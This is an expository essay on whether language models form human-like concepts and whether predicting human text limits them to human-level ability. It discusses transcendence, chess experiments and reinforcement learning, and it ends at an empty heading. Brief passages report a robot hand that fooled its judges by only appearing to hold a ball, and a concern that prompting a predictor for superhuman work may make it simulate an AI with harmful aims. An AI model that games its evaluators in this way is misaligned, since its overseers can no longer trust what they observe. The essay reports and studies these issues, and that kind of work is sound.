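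When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of all items, so that it grew with the set, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to a few hundred words, so missing information doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Language models that read the same captions agreed closely with one another, even on the fine ordering of pictures within a category. This suggests that someone looking for human concepts in a model can expect to find "car", but that finer distinctions depend on what kind of data a learner has.

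### Agreement with people

Models could agree with one another and still differ from us. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys evidence of shared structure across text, images, sound and brain recordings. In one study, a program matched pictures to ten category names without any paired examples and got 51.1 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure is real, but deny that it shows models are discovering the fundamental nature of reality. For example, the word "dragon" has much the same position in English and Portuguese, near the words for serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist.

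Their own explanation is that people made all the data. We write about things that occur together in our experience, and we photograph those same things, usually from eye level and with cameras that record only visible light. The structure that models share might therefore reflect human brains, or conditions on Earth, and might be missing from the data of an alien species. This is a serious objection to the Platonic hypothesis, but it helps the case for human-like concepts. If human experience is the common source, we have reason to expect models trained on our writing and photographs to resemble people in particular. We couldn't expect the same of a model trained on raw measurements that nobody had selected.

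Odd-one-out judgements like those Avitan and Golan used can test the resemblance more directly. Researchers can use many such choices to place the objects in a space where similar things are close together, then compare a model's space with the human one. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Changde Du and colleagues did this for 1,854 objects with ChatGPT-3.5 and a Gemini model that also handles images. Both models' spaces strongly resembled the human one, and people could easily interpret their dimensions, such as whether something is related to animals.

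In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared how well more than 75 vision models agreed with people. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* that a model's training data and objective strongly predicted this agreement, while its architecture and size hardly mattered. The finding about architecture supports Wentworth's claim that many kinds of mind find the same summaries, though the importance of the objective is evidence against the idea that any good learner will find them.

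Studdiford and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 77 openly available language models, none larger than 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Size again had little effect, and training on images as well as text also made little difference. The most human-like models included those trained to follow instructions and those with larger attention heads, the components that carry information between words.

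The result for instructions seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that assistants predict people's choices worse than their base models do. But a base model that represents banjos much as people do may still answer a question about them badly because it doesn't treat the text as a question. Verbal answers can also overstate how closely a model's concepts match people's. A model that has read what people say about lions could predict which things people consider similar to lions without using those similarities anywhere else. All the test items were solid objects, for which almost everyone already expected agreement.

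### What a general agent has to know

Jonathan Richens and colleagues published a theorem in 2025 that seems to offer a firmer guarantee. It applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps, nearly as reliably as the best possible agent. It shows that anyone who observes such an agent's choices can estimate the probability of each outcome of each action in its environment. The estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

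The method is like offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The agent must choose between two goals, that the door will open at most k times in 100 presses or that it will open more often. A competent agent chooses "more often" when k is 29 and "at most" when k is 30. This switch shows that the probability is about 0.3. With enough questions like this, the agent's choices yield a complete model of its environment. An agent that cares only about the next step needn't contain such a model.

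The theorem is good evidence that broad ability requires accurate information about the world, but it provides almost no evidence about human concepts. It starts from a fixed list of states that the agent can fully observe, such as "door open" and "door shut", and the disagreement about concepts is over what belongs on the list. It also doesn't show how the agent stores the information. A vast table of correct choices would satisfy the theorem, just as Block's machine could hold a convincing conversation using a table of stored replies. Finally, the theorem applies to agents pursuing goals, so it doesn't directly cover a base model that only predicts text.

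### Does likeness grow with ability?

If all three causes proposed by Huh and colleagues operate, more capable models should have more human-like concepts, at least while they learn from human data. Binz and colleagues found that newer base models predict people's choices in experiments better than older ones, and Olah saw concepts become clearer as vision networks improved. Huh and colleagues note that such trends could also arise because developers often set out to build systems that reason like people, and keep the designs that do.

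Other evidence suggests that the trend levels off. Model size had little effect in either large comparison with human similarity judgements. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. Those that beat the original study's best model on tests of reasoning and knowledge were less similar to vision models than the original trend predicted, and their similarity seemed to have reached a plateau. The same was true of base models alone. The trend partly continued when models were ranked by how well they predicted text or completed everyday scenarios. Those tests are closer to what base models train on, so similarity may be more closely related to skill at prediction than to general ability.

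There are also reasons to expect systems to share fewer concepts with people as they improve. The best text predictors already match human reading times less closely than weaker ones do. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one narrow task may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality. A reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, though it seems natural to us. A far more capable system might likewise have concepts that nobody has thought of yet but that will seem natural once someone does.

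That last possibility shows that "likeness" can mean two things: the share of human concepts that a model has, or the share of the model's concepts that people would recognise. Suppose people have 100 concepts in some field. A weak model has 80 of them and 20 of its own, while a stronger model has 95 of them and 900 of its own. The first share rises from 80 to 95 per cent, but the second falls from 80 per cent to less than 10. If natural abstractions are discrete, as Wentworth believes, growing ability could well have this effect, because a better model would add to the human concepts without replacing them. It would then be easier to find a known concept, such as fever, in the stronger model, but much harder to account for everything the model uses.

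Existing studies mostly measure the first kind of likeness. Nearest-neighbour scores and odd-one-out tests use objects that people have already named or photographed, so they would detect the 900 new concepts only if those concepts changed how the model groups objects like roses and buses.

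## Does predicting human text stop rewarding ability at the human level?

A model will acquire concepts that people lack only if something in its training favours them. According to a common argument, predicting human text never does:

1. People wrote the text that the model has to predict.
2. A complete model of those people would predict the text as well as possible.
3. A model of people needs no knowledge or skill that the people themselves lack.
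4. So once a model reaches the human level, becoming more capable can't lower its loss, and training stops pushing it further.

Cleo Nardo answers a version of this argument in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, where GPT-N stands for any future model that learns to predict internet text. The argument is that nobody yet knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't in the text and predicting the text doesn't require knowing it. The same reasoning applies to proofs too hard for any mathematician.

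The argument covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The question matters for working out which of a finished model's abilities and concepts could have come from that stage, though one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay on predictors and imitators called it academic because developers now add reinforcement learning and other methods.

### What the text records

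Nardo replies that people are only the last step in the process that produces the text. Suppose the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. People uploaded the games, but Stockfish chose the moves. In some position, a strong human player might consider three moves equally likely. A model that gave each of them a probability of one third would receive a penalty of 1.10 when the engine played one. A model that could calculate well enough to give that move a probability of 90 per cent would receive a penalty of only 0.11. The loss therefore rewards skill at chess up to the level of the engine.

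Nardo gives two definitions of learning chess in this way. Under the first, some part of the network works as a chess engine. Under the second, someone could build a short, fast chess program that repeatedly prompts the model to continue a game between two engines. Only the first definition requires looking inside the model. Nardo claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule out a language model becoming a superhuman player, and accepts that the model's design might.

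Engine games are unusual because a superhuman player chose the moves, but plenty of ordinary text, like the doctors' case histories, also depends on things its writers could not have foreseen. One reader of Nardo's post mentioned the results sections of scientific papers, which report experiments that people ran because they couldn't predict the results. Even a perfect model of a biologist's habits and beliefs would not predict a measurement that surprised her. So a complete model of the writers would not predict their text as well as possible.

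### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Even text that depends only on its writer can be harder to predict than to write. Yudkowsky imagines a list in which each entry gives a number followed by its two prime factors. Someone writing an entry might pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but the model is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89.

With larger primes, being able to factor the product reduces the penalty considerably. There are 1,061 four-digit primes. If we count each prime as one word, a model that couldn't factor the product and gave every four-digit prime an equal chance would get a penalty of 6.97 for the first prime. A model that could factor it would only have to guess which of the two factors came first, so its penalty would be 0.69.

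The task is hard because the list gives the product before the primes. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply, as the writer did. A writer usually knows something the reader doesn't yet know, such as which primes she picked or how her patient looked. The model has to infer it from the words so far, and working back from a result to its cause can take far more skill than working forward.

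Yudkowsky's other example uses cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters and is designed so that nobody can work back from the string to the text. Anyone can choose a sentence, compute its hash, and write down the hash followed by the sentence. A forger producing a realistic pair would do the same.

But training by prediction doesn't favour the forger's method, as a comment under Yudkowsky's essay explains. Suppose each character of the hash is one of sixteen. A model that chose a sentence in advance would predict that sentence's hash and nearly always be wrong, because the real text contains a different sentence. A model that gives all sixteen characters equal probability does better, with a loss of 2.77 per character. When this model generates text, though, it produces a random string followed by a sentence that doesn't match, so its output would fail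 a check that the forger's would pass.

Human error is a more everyday case. A pupil writes 27 + 15 = 32 and 48 + 36 = 74. Her teacher realises that she never carries, and expects her to write 36 + 59 = 85. The teacher could also play the pupil in a sketch, making the same mistake in each sum, without being any worse at arithmetic. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress playing this kind of role.

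Kulveit thought this less impressive than it sounds, because the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to follow the same faulty steps as the person who makes it. Predicting a random slip is like predicting a lottery draw, so trying would waste a system's limited resources. Both points seem right, but the teacher still had to work out from two answers which faulty steps to follow, and the pupil didn't.

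Even when today's models can outperform people at a task, they don't always imitate human performance accurately. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compares 50 people with several language models on memory tasks. The models scored close to the maximum, even when their prompts told them to behave like people with limited memory. A method based on principles from psychology brought them closer to the human results.

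### Is the task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky went further and called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit called this a type error, because predicting text is a task and being a human is a level of performance. The difficulty of a task depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the signals from a person's retina is also a task, and doing it perfectly would take as much understanding of the universe as predicting the internet perfectly, but people do it just well enough to get by. In actual performance, neither is better overall, because people can't predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 can't do what a human brain does.

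Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of the time by playing at random. Likewise, the difficulty of perfect prediction is a poor guide to the abilities of a model whose predictions are far from perfect.

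Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that human ability is not enough to solve the task. He had been replying to people who think an AI can't become smarter than the text it learns from. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong, but still thought this step in the argument was invalid.

A later reviewer accused the essay of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The title and last line make the bold claim that the *models* are predictors and not imitators. The modest claim is that the *training task* is prediction and that human-level ability isn't enough to do it perfectly. The reviewer preferred Nardo's post because it makes only the claim it can support.

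Another reader defended the essay, arguing that Kulveit was looking at the wrong part of the problem. The reader agreed that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about where a real model will end up. But to refute the ceiling argument, the reader said, the loss only has to be still falling as a model's capability reaches the human level. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended a similar reading, in which the task leaves room to do better than a human does.

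On that reading, the essay refutes the ceiling argument, but it gives much less support to its other conclusion, that the models would be unlikely to think like humans. If the loss keeps falling past the human level, training rewards any improvement in prediction, and a model might improve by making better use of concepts that people already have.

### People try the models' task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game in which 60 players read random passages from the web, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the real one. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, then still a leading model, was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which is less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player.

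Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliar tokens may have lowered the players' scores, since the gap between people and models narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. But that filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do, so it's hard to say which effect narrowed the gap.

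Training rewards a model for its whole set of probabilities, not just for its best guess, and nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues got around this by asking people to compare two tokens at a time. Suppose someone reads "So long and thanks for" and judges "the" to be 0.75 times as likely to come next as "all", "your" 0.34 times and "that" 0.18 times. If those are the only options, the probability of "all" must be

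1 / (1 + 0.75 + 0.34 + 0.18) = 0.44

The researchers used the language model GPT-2 small to choose likely tokens for the comparisons, and adjusted the estimate to allow for this. They then pooled 1,640 answers, assuming that everyone had the same probabilities in mind. People again did worse than the language models. The team's earlier account of the experiment, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reports that even a two-layer toy model beat people.

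This second result is less certain than the first. Players had to choose from eleven levels of confidence between 1 and 99 per cent, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The measure also penalizes overconfidence heavily, so part of the gap may come from people estimating probabilities badly.

Several readers of the earlier account doubted that the game measures what people can do. One argued that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and hear, but can't easily apply that ability to an unfamiliar computer game, and that GPT-3 would also fail if it had to play through a robot body. Another pointed out that AlphaGo beat people who had trained for years, whereas nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. Five hours without improvement is weak evidence against these objections.

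A different objection is that predicting text better than people doesn't amount to reaching the human level. One reader imagined a robot that learns tennis by predicting the muscle movements of expert players. Most people would say it had reached the human level when it could play as well as a person, however well it predicted the movements. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that the two abilities differ. A writer has to find only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to judge how likely each one is. This is how GPT-2 could predict better than people while writing worse.

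The experiment shows that the loss keeps falling after a model has passed people at prediction. The larger models in the study predicted better than the smaller ones, which already beat the human players, and the later models that Oh and Linzen call superhuman predict much better still. The experiment also complicates Olah's conjecture that concepts become alien beyond the human level, because, as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, even small models were already beyond the human level at the task they were trained on. Anyone who applies the conjecture therefore has to say which human level it refers to.

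### What the loss rewards, what a model learns and what it writes

Much of this dispute comes from confusing the training loss, the trained model and the model's output. The loss rewards abilities beyond the human level, as the primes and the chess engine show, but the reward may be tiny. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". The loss gives "Kenya" the same weight as "rainy" or "capital", although most people would treat the sentence as a test of geography.

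Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on a skill that no human has, and learning that skill would cut the loss on each such word by 5. The average loss would fall by 0.0005. Learning a newspaper's preferred wording might cut the loss on a word by only 0.1, but if it did so on one word in 100, the average loss would fall by 0.001, twice as much. A model with limited capacity may well learn the wording first.

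A model may also fail to learn something that would greatly reduce its loss. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, identify kinds of task on which the usual training method can fail to produce an accurate predictor. What a model does learn need not resemble its training goal. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander draws a comparison with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum thinks about neither. Kulveit expected that GPT-4 had learned some of its methods independently, because they helped it predict people, and others from the reasoning in human text.

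However, limited capacity doesn't always hold a model back. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn structure that the process generating its data didn't use. People often conclude the opposite from a mathematical version of the ceiling argument, which starts from the fact that no model can, on average, predict data better than the process that generated it. One of the paper's examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules.

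An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid just by applying the rules, but one with less would do better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so this observer has learned something that the generating process never used. By the same reasoning, a model far too small to simulate a writer's brain might summarise the writer's behaviour in concepts that the writer doesn't have.

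None of this guarantees that the model's output will be better than its sources. The closer a base model's probabilities are to the real frequencies, the more the text sampled from it resembles the training data. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) tests this by comparing how well a model predicts its own text with how well it predicts human dialogue. Base models predict both about equally well. Models later trained to follow instructions predict their own text very well and human text much less well. Base models therefore seem to write roughly as their sources do, and later training seems to move them away from that.

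### A superb predictor of weak writers

Predicting human text does not stop rewarding ability at the human level, but it does train a model to produce human-level output. A commenter called titotal imagined a far more advanced GPT trained on every chess game between humans and none involving computers. To predict how a champion such as Magnus Carlsen would play at his best, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would be learning to play as people do, so titotal expected it to be crushed by Stockfish, a chess engine built only to win.

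Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that records of games sometimes name the winner before the moves. If someone asked the model for a game that White wins, a good enough predictor would therefore favour moves that lead to a White win. Suppose that people playing White find the best move in some position 20 per cent of the time, and that they win 80 per cent of the games in which they find it and 40 per cent of the others. The best move then appears in 33 per cent of the games that White won, so asking for a White win improves the model's play. Researchers have since measured models that beat the players they learned from. But if people play a certain brilliant move only once in a million games, the same win rates would raise its probability to just two in a million.

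The problem is worse when all the writers are weak. If developers trained an enormous model only on the writing of people who are bad at mathematics, it could become very good at predicting them, and might need only a line or two to identify each writer's misunderstandings. But when it continued one of their solutions, the most likely next line would often be another mistake, and a better predictor would reproduce such mistakes more faithfully. Asking it to write as a great mathematician might not help, because the data would contain only these writers' impressions of how one sounds. The model might work out the correct answers to predict how the writers would miss them, but its training would never reward it for writing those answers where the writers would have got them wrong.

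## When a model outperforms the people it learned from

A base model reproduces people's mistakes along with their knowledge, but it has an advantage over each of them because it learned from them all. A crowd's answers can contain information that no member could have used alone. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can use that information to outscore the best person in the crowd.

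### Why a perfect predictor scores the average

In their setting, k experts answer questions, and a reward r(x, y) scores each answer y to each question x. An expert's overall score, R, is the average reward over a set of test questions. A model learns to predict the pooled answers, with nothing to indicate who gave which. Zhang and colleagues speak of transcendence when

R(model) > max R(expert i)

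This is a demanding standard, because beating a typical expert isn't enough.

They start with an ideal learner that has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, and they assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. They show in Proposition 1 that this learner never transcends if it samples answers from its own probabilities. A model reaches the lowest loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies of the answers, and each answer's frequency is the average of the probabilities the experts give it. A score is the sum of each answer's reward multiplied by its probability, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores. The model's score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

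The proposition is only about what the model writes, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the loss keeps rewarding ability past the human level.

### Turning down the temperature

The limit disappears if the model stops sampling answers with the probabilities it learned. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities, usually by raising each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while near zero the model almost always gives its most likely answer. This adjustment happens after training, so the model learns nothing new from it.

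A botanist and a lawyer take a quiz with four options per question, half of it about plants and half about law. Each knows all the answers in their own field and guesses on the rest, so each scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 on average. On a plant question, the botanist always gives the right answer and the lawyer gives it a quarter of the time. A model that perfectly predicts their pooled answers therefore assigns the right answer a probability of 0.625 and each wrong answer 0.125. The probabilities are the same on law questions. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it also scores 0.625 on average. If it always picks the most likely answer, it scores 1, because the right answer is the most likely one on every question.

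Lowering the temperature does harm when most people make the same mistake. If three people in five think the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other two know it is Canberra, a model that predicts their answers perfectly is right 40 per cent of the time. As the temperature falls, it is right less often, until it answers "Sydney" every time.

| Temperature | Score on the plant and law quiz | Probability of "Canberra" |
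|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.16 |
| Near zero | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, but the right answer can win without a majority. Two experts might each be right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise give one wrong answer, different for each expert. Averaged across the two, the right answer gets 40 per cent and each wrong one gets 30, so the right answer wins even though both experts are usually wrong.

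The vote can improve even on a single person's answers. Someone who knows arithmetic but writes a random number in one sum out of five will still give the right answer more often than any other, so a low-temperature model of this person makes no mistakes. But the pupil who never carries makes the same kind of mistake every time, so a low-temperature model of her will confidently write that 36 + 59 = 85.

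The theorem also covers any number of specialists, but the right answer's lead over each wrong answer shrinks as the number grows. With 100 specialists who each know one topic, the right answer to a four-option question gets a probability of 0.2575 and each wrong answer gets 0.2475. An ideal learner would still score 1, but a real network would have to learn this difference of one percentage point from limited data.

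### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where players have numerical ratings. They trained fairly small networks on games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the written record of each game one character at a time, without access to a board, the rules or anyone's rating. They then had each network play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at weak settings. A network lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

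At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level near 1500. This was a large gain for the first network, since under the usual rating formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93 per cent. These two networks surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players at any temperature.

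Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning per move only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the move that most of them would make avoids the blunder.

This explanation depends on the players' mistakes being diverse. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found less variety among stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does, because 1500-rated players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. This remains a hypothesis, since there were only three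 rating limits to compare. The measure also leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

That lack of repetition also means that the players can't literally have voted on most positions. The network must have treated similar positions alike, which goes beyond what the theorem describes. Even so, Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only that the model removes errors, and that their work is no evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't reach.

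### People who write about what they know

Proposition 1 assumes that a lawyer is as likely to answer a question about plants as a botanist is. In practice, people write more about their own subjects. If the botanist wrote 90 per cent of the plant answers in the data and the lawyer 90 per cent of the legal ones, the model would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925 at the ordinary temperature of 1, well above either expert's score. If those shares were reversed, it would score 0.325, well below both.

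Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, turn this into a condition for two experts, a and b. For a model to beat both of them without any change of temperature, the average over the test questions of

(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))

must be positive. Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a wrote the answer to x in the data. So the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. That isn't sufficient, because if one expert is right about everything, no mixture can beat her.

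The condition fails for some subjects. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that the people who write most about astrology are those who believe in it. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as facts.

Abreu and colleagues call this source of improvement *skill selection* and distinguish it from *skill denoising*, which cancels out scattered errors. They add *skill generalization*, in which a model answers a question that none of its sources could. To study all three, they invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, which no language model could already know. Simulated experts, each with their own mix of true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. The researchers then trained existing language models further on the paragraphs and asked them to complete statements of fact.

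| Source of improvement | What the data needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts who make different mistakes | With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model got over 80 per cent right near temperature zero, and close to 20 per cent at temperature 1 |
| Selection | Experts who write mostly about what they know | With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right, even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts |
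| Generalization | Examples of how to combine facts | The model got 34 per cent of questions right that no expert could answer, compared with 20 per cent for simple shortcuts |

The selection experiment is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Selection matters most when experts on other subjects share the same misconception, but the researchers seem to have generated each expert's false beliefs separately, so a majority vote could have contributed to the result.

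In the generalization test, one expert might know who wrote a novel and another might know where that person was born, but neither can say where the novel's author was born. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, along with 80,000 examples of two facts combined by an expert who knew both, but it usually failed to combine facts from different experts. More varied wording of the single facts raised its score only from 34 to 37 per cent. When it wrote down the author's name before answering, it got more than 60 per cent right. As Abreu and colleagues note, writing down this intermediate step reduces the problem to selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

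Anyone could have found the author's birthplace by asking two people. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out *skill discovery*, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a model can go beyond humanity.

### Better than anyone on the same question

The model that scores 1 on the quiz beats both experts overall, but on every question one of them does just as well. Cunningham calls a model "super-strong" only if it does better than whichever person is best on each question. He argues that averaging out errors and combining specialists can't achieve this. A model would have to join pieces of knowledge, as in the two-fact questions, find a pattern in the data that people have missed, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

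To illustrate the missed pattern, Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomers' records, which contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. Someone could ask it where Venus will be on 16 June, or have it complete a note that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If asked the question, the model would predict an astronomer's answer, which would be based on the accepted theory. When completing the note, it would have to predict the observation itself, and the best prediction would use the cycle. The same model could give a human answer to one prompt and a superhuman answer to the other. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this, but he cites research since the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when there were only a few facts to weigh.

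*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people can't put into words. Many people can see at once which of two summaries is clearer, but couldn't have written the clearer one or explained what makes it better. Developers can train a model to predict such judgements and then search for the text that it rates most highly. Cunningham describes an experiment of this kind in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. The comparison may have been unfair, because the judges had explicit criteria that the human writers may not have been trying to meet.

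This method can improve a model's writing, but only as far as people can judge what is better. Searching for what judges like can also turn up results that fool them, as with the robot hand that only seemed to be holding the ball.

People can also know what is going wrong without being able to prevent it. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) had operators steer robots through three delicate tasks, such as moving a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any. The operators succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. An AI coding agent then wrote software that blocked or softened risky commands, such as those that would tilt the plate too far, and revised it after watching recordings. With this help, the operators succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Robots trained on these assisted demonstrations, with the same software still running, succeeded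 60 to 70 per cent of the time. They far outperformed the unaided operators, but not the assisted operators they had learned from.

### Asking for a better author

Asking a chess model for a game that White wins can improve its play. *Decision Transformer*, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, extends this idea. It learned from records of attempts at a task and how well each one went. Users could then ask for a better result than any in the records, and sometimes get one. This works only as far as the link between actions and results in those records holds beyond them.

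With text, the equivalent is to write a prompt that a more capable author would plausibly continue. A user might give the model the title page of a paper by a leading research group, dated a few years in the future, and let it predict the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes this strategy as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from predictive models, but also identifies serious limits.

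One difficulty is that a predictor uses its prompt as evidence of what text is likely to follow. Until November 2026, nearly everyone who claimed in writing to have proved the Riemann hypothesis was wrong. Given a title announcing a proof, an excellent predictor would therefore have written another mistaken one.

Hubinger and his colleagues worried most that a more convincing prompt could lead a model to predict what some imagined AI would write, and that this AI might have harmful aims. The better the text a user asks for, the less likely it is that a person wrote it. Suppose a model begins 99.9 per cent sure that a document's author is human. If one in a million human documents and one in a thousand AI documents are good enough to fit the prompt, the author is as likely to be an AI as a person. If the standard rises so that only one in a billion human documents and one in ten thousand AI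 documents fit, the probability of an AI author rises to 99 per cent. Careful prompts can make a human author more plausible, but only for work that people could conceivably have done.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an author to imitate. In the version used for mathematics, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Prediction drives the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead tries to maximise

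Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y)

which is the model's own score on problem x. This is the quantity that Proposition 1 ties to the experts' average when the model only predicts them.

A simple version of the process shows how quickly a model can move away from the human behaviour it learned from. Suppose a model tries an unusual method in 1 per cent of its attempts, and that this method always works, while its usual methods work 10 per cent of the time. If developers keep only the successful attempts and retrain the model to match them, the unusual method's share rises to 9 per cent. After a second round it is 50 per cent, and after a third it is 91 per cent. Asking a chess model for a game that White wins amounts to one round of this filtering. Repeated rounds can make a rare method the model's usual one, and the model can then build on it to find others that no person has tried.

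Cunningham makes a similar point about programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves. They aren't imitating anyone, because the rules of the game determine whether they have won. He treats training on people's ratings as a different case, because the standard is still human opinion.

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton built a general argument on this difference in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have already used most of the high-quality human data and that valuable new discoveries lie outside it by definition, so systems should learn mainly by acting and observing what follows. They also criticize rewards from people who judge an action without seeing its effects, because a system can't discover a strategy that its judges undervalue. Someone who has tasted a cake can judge the recipe better than someone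 who has only read it. One of their examples of learning from experience is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a compatible conclusion from the economics of training. They use a formula that relates a model's loss to the amount of computation, C, spent on training it:

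L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 per cent of the loss above 1.7, so each successive increase improves the model less. The 1.7 is the unpredictability that remains in the text even for an ideal predictor, not the loss of a model that knows only what people know. On this account, all predictors of human text converge on the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues say their forecast may not hold for reinforcement learning, or for models that train on their own output, because these methods change what the models learn.

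### New ability or ability drawn out?

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts their base models caught up and often overtook them.

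In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems in 1 per cent of its attempts. Training raises its success on one problem to 60 per cent but eliminates the rare approach that worked on the other. With a single attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 1 to 30 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves one and never solves the other. Training has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

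*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite. After much longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had. Both results can be right, since the amounts and kinds of training differed. Short training may mainly make a model favor methods it already has, while longer training may give it time to develop others.

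The dispute also depends on what it means for an ability to be "in" the base model. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. But if a proof has 1,000 steps and the base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the proof is less than 1 in 10^45. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.9 per cent, the chance becomes 37 per cent. Every step was within the base model's ability, but nobody could have obtained the whole proof from it, so for practical purposes the trained model has a new ability.

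### The mathematical results of 2026

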